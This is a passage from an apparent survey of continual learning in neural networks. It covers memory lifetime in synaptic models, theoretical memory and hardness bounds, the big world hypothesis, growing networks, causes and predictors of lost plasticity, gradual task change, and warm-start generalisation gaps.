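These estimates are optimistic in assuming that the observer can read every synapse. They also assume that each memory arrives once and is unrelated to the others. But treating synapses as two-position switches is pessimistic for artificial networks, whose weights can usually take thousands of values. Fusi reports that synapses with m levels can extend memory lifetime by a factor of up to m², although for a fixed m, the lifetime with fast-learning synapses still grows only with the logarithm of N. A larger q still makes new memories stronger and old ones shorter-lived.

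### Synapses with several timescales

With a single learning rate, a network has to trade the strength of its memories against how long they last. In 2005 Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed the cascade model, in which every synapse has several rates. Each synapse is still either weak or strong, but each strength has a series of states that are progressively harder to change. When a strong synapse gets another signal to strengthen, it may move to a strong state that is harder to change. If it later becomes weak, it starts in the weak state that is easiest to change. Some synapses therefore hold old memories while others are ready for new ones.

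In the cascade model, the signal fades roughly as 1/t instead of exponentially. Its initial strength and its lifetime both grow with √N, whereas a simple switch can achieve only one of these. Fusi adds that a mixed population of fast and slow switches follows the same scaling laws, but the cascade gives a stronger signal because its rates interact.

Benna and Fusi went further by letting the fast and slow parts of a synapse influence each other in both directions. They describe the model as a row of beakers joined by tubes, in which the level of the first beaker is the synapse's strength. Adding liquid to that beaker strengthens the synapse, and removing it weakens it. Each change spreads slowly down the row, while the later beakers pull the first one's level back towards their own. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before it and each tube half as wide, so the far end responds very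 slowly. With these proportions, the memory fades as 1/√t.

The slowest a memory can fade in a synapse with a limited range is roughly 1/√t, where t is the memory's age. If the synapse's strength is the sum of all its past changes, each multiplied by a factor r that depends on its age, and the changes are random, then the variance of the strength is proportional to the sum of r². With r = 1/√t, that sum is 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on, which reaches only about 14 after a million memories, so the strength typically strays about four times as far as one change would move it. If r fell as slowly as t to the power −¼, the sum would reach about 2,000, and the strength would typically stray about 45 times as far as one change would move it, and this distance would keep growing. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* describes Benna and Fusi's result as an upper bound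 for any synapse with a finite range.

With enough beakers, the lifetime grows as N/log N. Leaving out constant factors, a million synapses give a lifetime of about 72,000 memories, compared with 370 for the switches. This requires extra storage at every synapse. The slowest timescale roughly quadruples with each added beaker, so a lifetime near a million memories requires about ten beakers. New memories also start out weaker, by a factor of about √10.

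The extra storage doesn't explain the gain by itself. In one of Benna and Fusi's simulations, each synapse has ten variables with 40 levels each, which take about 53 bits. A million of these synapses use as much storage as 53 million simple switches, but the best lifetime with the switches would be only about 2,700 memories.

However, the design's performance drops sharply if strengthening and weakening don't balance over time. Benna and Fusi think the brain actively maintains this balance, but a real stream of tasks may push a weight in one direction for a long time.

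### Storing facts and storing rules

The synaptic model describes how long a memory lasts when data arrives in a stream. A separate question is how much information the weights could hold if the network had all the data at once. A weight stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information, and how much of that a network can use depends on its design. For the perceptron, a single unit that gives a yes or no answer, we can calculate the amount with a classical counting argument.

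With two weights and no threshold, a perceptron separates points in a plane with a line through the origin. Turning the line produces 8 of the 16 possible yes-or-no labelings of four points in general position. With N weights, a perceptron can likewise produce exactly half of all labelings of 2N such points. In a large perceptron, this fraction drops sharply as the number of points passes 2N. With 1,000 weights, it is about 99% for 1,900 points, half for 2,000, and between 1 and 2% for 2,100. A large perceptron can therefore store about two bits per weight, provided that training finds the right weights.

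At about two bits per weight, a network would need about 17 million weights to store a list of a million random ten-digit phone numbers, which is about 33 million bits. This rate is only a rough guide for deeper networks, which can use their weights differently. It also applies to arbitrary facts, such as random labels. Learning some of these doesn't help the network learn the next one, so each needs its own space.

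A network can store a rule once and use it many times. A network that has learned to add can answer far more questions than it could store as separate facts, and two skills that use the same rule can share the weights that represent it. Dividing a network's capacity in bits by the size of a task's training set is therefore a poor way to estimate how many skills it can learn. Benna and Fusi deliberately leave these space savings out of their synaptic model by assuming that whatever a new memory shares with old ones has already been removed. They calculate how long the incompressible remainder lasts.

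### What the proofs rule out

Two mathematical results appear to show that continual learning without forgetting is infeasible in general if the requirements are stricter than most practical systems need. The results apply to any possible learning algorithm.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, start from the weights that are good enough for each task, for instance those whose average error is below some limit. After every task, an optimal learner must produce weights that are good enough for all the tasks so far, and it must do this for every sequence of tasks drawn from a permitted collection. It may carry forward any extra information, but it can reuse old data only if it has saved them.

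They conclude that such a learner needs "perfect memory". In the two-weight model, for example, every setting with a first weight of 1 solves task A. A learner that remembers only the solution it found, (1, 0), cannot tell that (1, −1.33) is safe and (0.36, −0.48) is not. The next task might rule out any given solution, so the learner must know which alternatives remain. Formally, it must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every group of surviving solutions that possible future tasks could distinguish from the others. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the permitted tasks are varied enough to single out any such group.

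Perfect memory in this sense can take much less storage than a complete record of the past. In the two-weight model, the total squared error over any number of examples depends on six running sums: those of x₁², x₁x₂, x₂², x₁y, x₂y and y², where y is the target. If "good enough" means a perfect fit, the learner never needs more than these six numbers. With d weights it needs roughly d²/2 numbers, which is a lot for a large model but doesn't grow with the number of tasks. No comparable summary is known for deep networks in general.

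Knoblauch and colleagues also conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. To fit old and new tasks together, the learner must find a point where two sets of solutions overlap, which is at least as hard as deciding whether they overlap. They say this is already hard for polytopes (shapes with flat sides), which arise even in linear models with a cap on the error for each example.

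The claim of hardness seems too strong for the linear example. If the learner has kept the examples, finding weights that satisfy all the caps is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. Any hardness in the linear case would have to come from how the learner has stored its past. The claim is more plausible for deep networks, but worst-case hardness need not stop gradient descent from working on ordinary problems. Knoblauch and colleagues themselves point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate methods with guarantees, and in 2020 nobody had tried to derive one for continual learning.

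The stronger limit is on memory. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, study a learner that meets k tasks in sequence and can draw as many examples as it likes from the current one. When it moves on, it keeps only what is in its memory. At the end, its error on every task must be at most ε. One rule from a known collection fits all the tasks perfectly, so the tasks never conflict. Even so, for some collections of rules the learner needs memory proportional to

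k × d × b / ε

where b is the number of bits per example and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the collection of rules is. Ten times as many tasks take ten times as much memory, so in the worst case there is no saving over training a separate learner for each task.

In a simplified version of the proof, the first k tasks each show some items from a different category, all labelled 1. A learner can get these right by always answering 1, without remembering any items. The final task shows other items from one of those categories, all labelled 0. To do well on both this task and the earlier task on the same category, the learner has to know which items it saw earlier. It couldn't have predicted which category would come up, so it had to remember the items from every category.

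Any single rule in the collection takes only about d × b bits to write down, so the learner may need far more memory to find the rule than to store it. A network with ample room for a solution to every task could still be too small to find that solution in one pass.

Chen and colleagues show that a learner needs less memory if it can go through the whole sequence more than once. With c passes, it can manage with memory of about (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b, ignoring slower-growing factors. For 1,000 tasks and an error limit of 1%, k/ε is 100,000. One pass can take memory on the order of 100,000 times d × b, but with ten passes the multiplier falls to about 10. The method trains several learners, gives more weight in later passes to what earlier ones got wrong, and combines the learners' votes. A learner that must instead answer with a single rule from the original collection gains much less from extra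 passes.

This fits what Evron and colleagues found in linear models, where forgetting diminishes when tasks are repeated. It also suggests why replay is useful, since stored examples let a learner train again on some of its earlier data.

Chen and colleagues prove that some collections of tasks are this hard, but not that ordinary tasks are. Their construction depends on many details that turn out to matter only at the end. Languages, games and laboratory procedures may share enough structure for a learner to predict what is worth keeping. In a sufficiently simple case, such as the six running sums, memory needn't grow with the number of tasks. It is an empirical question how close realistic tasks come to either extreme.

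Storing more examples can also help a learner generalise. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) derives an upper limit on the gap between error on the training data and error on unseen data. Other things being equal, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of new and stored examples, so adding 3,000 stored examples to 1,000 new ones halves it. The limit also depends on how much information the weights contain about the data. For some deterministic training methods that quantity is infinite, so the formula provides no guarantee.

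### Choosing what to forget

Both proofs are about a learner that must stay good at every task it has met. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) instead set the goal of earning the highest average reward over an unlimited future with limited computation. A learner with this goal loses no reward by forgetting something that never matters again. One of the paper's examples is a system that predicts electricity prices. It needs to remember last winter only as far as doing so helps it predict future prices.

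In a follow-up paper, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this into an equation. An agent sees a stream of observations X and carries a state U, which is everything it retains from the past. Its capacity is the most information that U can hold about that past. The agent's error is the information about the future that it could have used but didn't, and it splits into two parts:

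- **forgetting** is useful information that was in the old state but is missing from both the new state and the latest observation
- **implasticity** is useful information in the latest observation that the agent failed to add to its state

Suppose an agent that can store only one bit sees two random bits, first a and then b, and later sees the same two bits again. The agent stores a. When b arrives, it can keep a and ignore b, which is one bit of implasticity, or replace a with b, which is one bit of forgetting. Either way, it will have to guess one of the bits when they return. If a never comes back, though, the agent can replace it without making its later predictions worse.

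This definition depends on what the agent will need in the future, whereas the accuracy table from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measures performance on old tasks. The definition is closer to what the owner of a system in use cares about, but it is much harder to apply because nobody knows which old skills will be needed. Implasticity also differs slightly from loss of plasticity, since an agent that has always ignored half of what it sees has high implasticity but may have lost no plasticity.

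A limited agent may need to keep learning even if the world follows fixed rules, because it can't hold everything relevant at once and different knowledge can become useful when it moves to a different part of the world. The paper allows for an exception. One example is an agent that has room for 100 phone numbers and is equally likely to need any number it has ever seen. Constantly swapping old numbers for new ones works no better than keeping the first 100, so the agent can stop learning without doing any worse.

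Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the real world is rarely like that. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argues that the world must be far more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. Every agent must therefore rely on severe approximations, and it does best by continually adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. This argument underlies the big world hypothesis. It implies that some forgetting is unavoidable, so a designer has to decide which knowledge the agent should give up.

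In a talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed gives a more cautious version, that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent "for many problems". An agent's job isn't necessarily larger than the agent just because the whole world is. A network that reads postcodes can ignore nearly everything that other agents do, and a large enough one might learn the job and then stop learning. The hypothesis is much more convincing for a general assistant whose users keep bringing it new problems.

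*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* tries to remove this dependence on size. It objects that earlier theories impose a limit on the agent by hand, and proposes a setting in which the agent is constrained whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment. This constraint need not cause much error on any particular task, though.

To test the role of size, Kumar and colleagues propose benchmarks in which error falls as a power of capacity. In the simplest case, ten times the capacity leaves a tenth of the error, however large the agent already is. They contrast this with the usual tests based on scrambled digits or relabelled images, where extra capacity soon stops helping. In one candidate benchmark, the agent predicts part of a long row of cells that changes by a simple fixed rule, called Rule 110, while most of the row stays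 hidden. No finite network could succeed on such a test by being big enough to remember everything.

### Letting the network grow

If a network of fixed size has to forget, an engineer can let it grow instead. The oldest way to do this is to add a new set of weights for each task and freeze the previous ones. Knoblauch and colleagues note that memory then grows linearly with the number of tasks. This satisfies the worst-case bound, but it uses the worst-case amount of memory even when the tasks have a lot in common.

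Newer designs are meant to grow only when growth is worthwhile. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a network that can add units, layers and inputs throughout its life. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it has no effect on the network's answers at first. Training adjusts a working copy of the network, which replaces the version in use only if it scores better on recent labelled data held out of training.

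In Xie's own comparison with EWC at matched numbers of weights, the growing network did at least as well on adaptation and retention combined in three of four lifelong tasks. EWC adapted better in the fourth. Several of Xie's predictions about growth's benefits failed or went untested because the tasks didn't strain the network's capacity. These are one researcher's results on small problems, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than that it solves forgetting.

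A skill that hasn't come up recently may be missing from the recent held-out data used to test changes, so the system could accept an update that damages it. Adding units makes room for new knowledge, but the system still needs a way to tell which old knowledge to protect. It also needs a limit on its size. If there is always more to learn, a network that grows whenever growth improves its score will keep getting larger and more expensive to run. Once it reaches the maximum size its owner has set, it is a fixed-size network again.

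## How networks lose the ability to learn

Ordinary training on one task after another can leave a network worse at learning than it was when its weights were random, even if it has plenty of spare capacity and nothing protects its old weights. This hardening is unintended, and removing a penalty on changes to old weights doesn't cure it.

Psychologists found the first signs that networks can lose the ability to learn in the early 2000s, according to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023). When they added examples to a small network's training set partway through training, the network learned the new examples less well than the original ones, even after the same number of passes. Dohare and colleagues wanted to know whether modern deep networks have the same weakness and how bad it gets.

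### Two thousand pairs of pictures

One experiment uses ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, to make a long sequence of small tasks. In each task, the network learns to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. It makes 250 passes over 600 training images of each kind, takes a test on 100 new images of each, and moves on to another pair. A thousand categories give about half a million pairs, so the tasks don't run out. They don't get harder on average, so if the scores fall, the network is learning less well.

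The deep network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, so its error rate roughly doubled. A linear network, which has no hidden layers, does about as well, so by then the deep network's hidden layers gave it almost no advantage.

Accuracy eventually declined at all three reported step sizes. With the largest, 0.01, the network did best on the first two tasks and then declined until it was worse than the linear network. With 0.001 and 0.0001, accuracy improved for a while before it fell, and ended only slightly above the linear network's. Each setting had 30 runs, and one of the researchers reproduced the experiment independently.

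The researchers reset the weights into the network's two output units at the start of every task, which makes the tasks easier by removing interference from old answers at the output. The reset also rules out an explanation that Dohare and colleagues give for an earlier result by Chaudhry and colleagues, whose networks mostly stopped having trouble with new tasks once the old output units were gone.

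A test that needed less computation used handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. The network saw each of the 60,000 images once per task. Its accuracy again rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. In a shorter run of 150 tasks, networks with 100 units per layer lost the most plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some. Extra capacity helps, but a shortage of it can't be the whole explanation, since the experiment doesn't require the network to keep what it learned before.

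### Keeping the old data, or the same world

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the later version in *Nature*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) also tested a network that continues training on all its earlier data. It starts with five categories from the CIFAR-100 image set and gets five more at each stage. They compared it with a network of the same design that starts from random weights at every stage and trains on the same categories.

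The experienced network did better than the fresh one at first, which shows that earlier learning can help. After 40 categories the advantage began to disappear, and with all 100 the experienced network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh one's. The network had 18 layers, and its training already included a penalty on large weights. The comparison uses test accuracy, so it can't show whether the network had trouble fitting the new data or fitted them but generalised badly.

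The *Nature* paper also reports an experiment with a simulated ant-shaped robot that earns rewards for moving forward efficiently. The robot learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for learning from rewards. The floor's friction changed every 2 million time steps, so the robot had to adjust its walk. PPO did well until the first change, then did worse and worse after each one.

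When the researchers instead kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps the ant was failing in every attempt. Experiments of this kind typically stop at 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. The ant had forgotten a good way of walking and lost the ability to learn another. Even though its environment stayed the same, the data it was learning from changed because its behaviour changed.

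### Returning to the same games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar decline in Rainbow, an agent for playing Atari 2600 games. It played five games in a fixed cycle, 20 million frames at a time, without having its weights reset. Each time it returned to a game, it had to learn it again, usually more slowly than on the previous visit and to a lower score, until eventually it showed no improvement at all. It would have done better starting from scratch on every game.

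That comparison uses an idealised baseline. The researchers repeated the learning curve from Rainbow's first visit to each game instead of running an agent with regular resets. They had only five runs per curve because some experiments took 50 days, and they present the results as a demonstration that such failures can happen.

They also took measurements inside the network during the game Alien. By the cycling agent's tenth visit, its weights were changing only 20% as much as they had on the first, compared with 75% for an agent that played only Alien. The cycling agent's loss was still large, so it had plenty left to learn, but its gradients had nearly vanished. Less than 1% of the units in the hidden layers just before the output had nonzero outputs.

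### Units that stop responding

Most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. When the sum is negative, a small change to the incoming weights leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is also zero.

Suppose a unit has two inputs between 0 and 1, no constant term and the weights (0.5, 0.2). If one large training step moves the weights to (−0.3, −0.1), the weighted sum of its inputs can never be positive. No later example can then produce a gradient that would move the weights back, so the unit is dead. A unit that responds to very few inputs is usually called dormant, and it still learns, but only rarely.

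Dohare and colleagues count a unit as dead if it outputs zero for every one of 2,000 images chosen at random at the start of a task. On the scrambled digits, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks with a step size of 0.01. A dead unit in a deeper layer can revive if the layers below it change, but a unit in the first layer can't revive this way because its inputs come straight from the image.

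There is good evidence that dead units caused Rainbow to get worse at relearning games. Abbas and colleagues replaced its ReLUs with pairs of units that receive the same sum with opposite signs, so that one of each pair is almost always active. The agent still forgot each game between visits, but it no longer got worse at relearning them.

Networks can also lose plasticity without dead units. Dohare and colleagues show this with a small problem, Slowly-Changing Regression, whose inputs are strings of bits. Some bits are random in each example, and the rest stay fixed except that one of them flips at regular intervals. A fixed network with 100 hidden units produces the correct answers. The learner has only five hidden units, so it can only roughly approximate those answers and has to keep adjusting as the inputs change. Its error increased over time with all six kinds of unit tested, including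 leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of every negative sum and so never block the gradient completely.

### Weights that grow

The average size of the weights also grew steadily in the scrambled-digit experiments. Large weights can slow learning in several ways. The easiest to calculate occurs in networks with normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. Doubling all the weights into a normalised layer doubles its raw outputs, but the rescaling cancels the change. Such a layer is called scale-invariant because its final output depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

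If multiplying the weights w by c leaves the loss L unchanged, the gradient shrinks by the same factor:

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c

Doubling the weights therefore halves the length of a training step. The weight vector is also twice as long, so the step changes its direction by only about a quarter as much. For example, with weights (1, 0), a gradient of (0, 1) and a step size of 0.1, one step turns the weight vector by about 5.7 degrees. With weights (2, 0), the gradient is (0, 0.5), and the same step size turns the vector by only 1.4 degrees.

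Plain gradient descent alone makes such a layer's weights grow. Since the loss doesn't depend on the weight vector's length, the gradient is always at right angles to the vector, so each step makes it longer. If the gradient's size, measured at a fixed vector length, stays about the same, the squared length eventually grows with the square root of the number of steps. The effective step size falls in inverse proportion to the squared length, so after a hundred times as many steps it is a tenth of what it was. The layer therefore hardens on an unintended schedule much like the ones chosen deliberately for a constant world.

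As weights grow, the effective step size shrinks less with optimisers that adjust for gradient size, because their steps don't get shorter when the gradient does. With these optimisers, doubling the weights roughly halves the effective step size.

When Dohare and colleagues added normalisation to the scrambled-digit network, it did better than the plain network at first but worse later. By then it also had more dead units and less varied features, so a shrinking effective step size is only one possible explanation.

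### Features that become redundant

A hidden layer is most useful for new tasks when its units respond differently from one another. If 1,000 units all rise and fall together, the next layer gets no more information from them than from one. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the effective rank. They record the units' outputs on 2,000 examples as a matrix and compute its singular values, which give the strength of the outputs along each independent direction. If p_k is the share of the kth value in the total, then

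effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.2, because one direction dominates.

The effective rank fell as the scrambled-digit networks lost plasticity. The proposed explanation is that training finds a solution to the current task that needs only a few directions. The network then starts the next task with the features from that solution instead of the varied random features of a fresh network. This is plausible, but a low rank isn't always a fault. Gradient descent often favours low-rank solutions, and a network that has solved its task may not need the other directions.

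### Curvature that disappears

Another explanation involves the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian describes. If the loss curves very sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, no single step size works well in all of them.

With gradient descent on the loss ½(100a² + 0.01b²), where a and b are two weights, any step size above 0.02 makes a overshoot further with every step. A step size of 0.01 brings a to zero in one step, but b then takes about 7,000 steps to get halfway to zero, because the loss curves much less steeply along b. Large weights can make such differences in curvature worse, which is another way their growth may slow learning.

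*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) cites two groups who say networks lose the ability to learn because the training loss curves in fewer directions than before. Lewandowski and colleagues proposed this explanation first, and He and colleagues (2025) call this loss of curved directions "spectral collapse". The usual measure is the Hessian's rank, for example the number of directions that together account for 99% of its squared curvature. If that number is small, training on the new task can make quick progress in only a few directions.

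### Leftovers in the optimiser

Many networks learn with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a record of recent gradients. For each weight it maintains a running average m of the gradient and another running average v of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The weight then moves by −ηm/√v. With the standard settings (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999), m adjusts to new gradients about a hundred times faster than v does.

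This can make updates too large or too small when a new task begins. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 0.01 and jumps to 1. After 12 steps, m has reached 0.72, but √v is still only 0.11, so the update is about 6.6 times the nominal step size. If the gradient instead drops from 1 to 0.01, √v shrinks slowly, and the updates are still less than 2% of the nominal step size after 1,000 steps.

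Setting β₁ equal to β₂ prevents the oversized updates, because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. Dohare and colleagues report that Lyle and colleagues showed in 2023 that the standard settings cause a large loss of plasticity. In the ant experiment with changing friction, setting both β₁ and β₂ to 0.99 reduced the failure, but performance still declined as the friction kept changing.

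The records are out of date for only a few thousand steps, so they can't directly explain a decline over hundreds of long tasks. But an oversized update can do lasting damage, for instance by killing units. Stale records aren't necessary for loss of plasticity, since the scrambled-digit networks in the main tests learned by plain gradient descent, which keeps no such records.

### Why no single cause is enough

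Dohare and colleagues' comparison of training methods on the scrambled digits shows that none of these causes fully explains the loss of plasticity by itself. If one did, removing it would restore plasticity, and networks with similar measurements would learn about equally well.

| Training method | Average weight | Dead units | Effective rank | Learning of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | grows | increase | falls | declines |
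| Penalty on large weights | stops growing | increase | falls | declines less |
| Shrinking the weights and adding noise | stops growing | fewer than plain | lower than plain | almost no decline |
| Dropout | like plain | like plain | like plain | declines more |
| Adam | like plain | about 60% early on | large early drop | declines severely |

The penalty stopped the weights from growing, but dead units kept increasing and the network still lost some plasticity. Shrinking the weights and adding noise almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, even though the effective rank was lower than with plain training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, left all three measurements about the same but made the loss of plasticity worse. Dohare and colleagues conclude from this that there must be other causes.

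According to Wang and colleagues, Lyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that weight size, weight rank, dead units and feature rank each related to plasticity differently in different settings. Lewandowski and colleagues constructed cases in which several of these measures were misleading.

A network can learn only if gradients reach its weights, the updates are large enough relative to those weights, and its features differ between inputs that need different answers. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others appear normal, and one failure can lead to another. For example, a large update can create dead units, which then reduce the rank of the features. A repair that restores learning therefore doesn't show that the cause it targeted was the only one.

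### Predicting which networks can still learn

Wang and colleagues ask whether any of these measurements, taken before training on a new task, can predict how well a network will learn it. They define the gain from k training steps as the share of the current loss that those steps remove. A gain of 0.3 after 100 steps means the loss has fallen by 30%.

They first prove that a high rank does not guarantee that a network can learn a new task. Suppose a network is trained on 100 inputs. Its features respond to 98 of them in 98 independent ways but are all zero for the last two, so its rank is 98 out of a possible 100. If its output weights are zero and the new task is to output 1 for one of those two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, every gradient is zero and the network never learns. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights would very probably remove most of the loss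 in a single step. The example is artificial, but it shows why a measure that ignores the new task's labels can fail.

Their own measure, optimization readiness, uses the labels. Let g be the gradient on the whole of the new task, L the loss, and V the variance of the gradient from one small batch to the next. Then

readiness = (|g|²/L) × |g|²/(|g|² + V)

The first factor is high when the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss. The second is near 1 when small batches give similar gradients and near 0 when the noise is much larger than the gradient. If |g|² is 4, L is 2 and V is 12, the readiness is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

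Wang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, one step reduces the loss on average by at least a fraction equal to the readiness divided by 4B, where B is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. With B = 10, the expected reduction for the network in the example is at least 1.25%. The theorem covers only one step of plain gradient descent.

To test longer training, the researchers saved small networks at regular intervals during long sequences of tasks. They then compared pairs of saved networks to see how often each measure correctly predicted which would gain more on a new task. Guessing would be right half the time.

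| Measure | Slowly-Changing Regression, 1 step | 100 steps | Scrambled digits, 1 step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of features | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

Readiness was the best predictor throughout, though on the digits its lead over effective rank shrank to less than three percentage points after 100 steps. On the digits, networks with more active units usually learned less, so the share of active units predicted learning worse than guessing would. That is hard to reconcile with inactive units being the main problem there.

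Readiness is computed from the same gradient that determines the first step, so its high accuracy after one step isn't surprising. It still works after 100 steps, which is more impressive, but 100 steps is a short time compared with a full task, and the digit networks had only 100 units per layer. The measure also needs labelled examples from the new task, so it can't forecast years in advance when a network will stop learning. It is better suited to quickly checking whether a network is ready for the new task. In the regression problem, ten examples were enough for readiness to beat the other measures, but on the digits its accuracy dropped when it had fewer examples.

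The saved networks also show that random weights aren't always the most plastic. The gains rose quickly over the first tasks before declining, perhaps because early learning helped with similar later tasks. Dohare and colleagues also saw early improvements.

### What if the world changes gradually?

Most of these experiments replace one task with another all at once. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that this exaggerates the problem, since real change is often slower. One of their examples is the word "sick", which has come to mean "cool" while keeping its older meaning.

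In one test, a network memorised random labels for 5,120 images of digits, and every new task gave the same images new random labels. With abrupt changes and no countermeasures, accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. In the gradual version, the labels changed in 50 small stages, first from the old label to an equal mixture of all ten, then to the new label. The network then kept most of its ability to learn, with a minor loss after task 35.

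Abrupt changes caused a large drop in accuracy after 20 tasks. A single intermediate stage reduced the drop, and 50 stages kept accuracy nearly perfect. These results help rule out the explanation that the benefit comes from a partial reset at the equal mixture, where the network learns to give the same answer for every image. The version with a single intermediate stage also passes through that mixture, and it did much worse than the version with 50.

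Liu and Mou found similar benefits with larger image networks and with a small language model. For the language tasks, they gradually replaced old examples with new ones instead of blending the labels. In one task, the model had to learn a cipher and apply it to new text. Abrupt changes caused a large drop after 12 tasks, and gradual replacement largely prevented it. On images with scrambled pixels, an ordinary network lost only about 10 percentage points over 100 tasks with abrupt changes, so gradual changes had less loss to prevent. Each result is an average over five runs.

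They also prove that gradient descent can follow the bottom of a valley as it moves, if each change shifts the loss surface only slightly. But the proof assumes that every change warps the surface without changing the valley's depth, so a good solution to the new task always exists near the old one. It also assumes that the network reaches the bottom before the next change, which may not happen with a stream of real data.

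Abbas and colleagues' results partly support the idea that milder changes do less harm. When Rainbow cycled through modes of a single game instead of different games, it clearly lost plasticity in only one of the three games tested, Breakout. The worst losses there were mostly in modes that changed how the player controls the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on later visits and exceeded its earlier scores.

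In Slowly-Changing Regression, by contrast, the learner gets worse even though only one of the slowly changing bits flips at a time. Its five hidden units can't represent the whole rule, whereas Liu and Mou's networks could fit their tasks almost perfectly. Gradual change may therefore protect a network with spare capacity better than one that must constantly overwrite its approximations, though neither study tested this directly.

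A deployed learner would probably face both gradual and abrupt change. Tax rules can change on a single day, but returns under the old rules keep arriving for months, so the data shift more gradually than the law. A robot that moves from a warehouse to a hospital has no such overlap. An engineer could blend the two sets of data, but only by storing old examples and delaying full adaptation to the hospital. Few real learners would ever have to learn a new random label for every familiar object, so the collapse to guessing within 50 tasks is a poor estimate of how quickly a deployed network would harden.

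A system that learns from its own actions might deteriorate even in a perfectly steady environment. The ant on the floor with constant friction faced no sudden change, but it still lost the ability to walk.

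## Networks that still learn but generalise worse

After long training, a network may remain trainable but generalise worse than a fresh network. Researchers often call this a loss of plasticity too. For example, Dohare and colleagues count worse performance after pretraining as an important case of lost plasticity, even though a pretrained network can fit its training images perfectly and still do worse on new ones.

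Neither training error nor test accuracy is enough on its own to identify a loss of generalisation. After 50 tasks with abrupt changes of cipher, Liu and Mou's small language model scored only 20% on unseen text, but it could have scored that low because it had learned the training data poorly or because it generalised poorly. Their random-label tasks are easier to interpret because random labels follow no rule, so a decline can only mean that the network has become worse at memorising. Clear evidence of lost generalisation requires a network that matches a fresh one in training accuracy but has lower test accuracy.

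### Training on half the data first

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found such networks in an ordinary situation. When new data arrive, a company may continue training its model from the existing weights because starting again from random ones seems wasteful. This is called a warm start.

They split sets of labelled images in half at random, trained a network on one half until it converged, and then trained it on both halves together. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on both halves from random weights. The old images stay in the training set and the new ones come from the same distribution, so the network has no old task to forget and no new one to adjust to. These are the accuracies on held-out images when the networks learned with Adam:

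| Network and images | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| 18-layer network, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Three-layer network, house numbers | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer networks fitted their training images equally well with either start, so the generalisation gap did not show in the training curves. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to worsen generalisation. When images arrived 1,000 at a time and the network trained to convergence after each addition, the gap widened as the data accumulated.

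Ash and Adams then looked for settings that would close the gap. They tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates, and let these differ between the two rounds of training. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights correlated little with the weights from the first round. In effect, these networks had lost what they learned in the first round. Penalties on large weights and two other forms of regularisation helped, but fresh networks with the same regularisation still did better.

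None of these experiments used data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or a learning-rate schedule. Both are common in practice, so the size of the gap may be different in a well-tuned system. A warm start can also help. When Ash and Adams pretrained a network on one image set and then trained it on another, pretraining often improved accuracy if the second set was small. Once the second set was large enough, a fresh start often did better.

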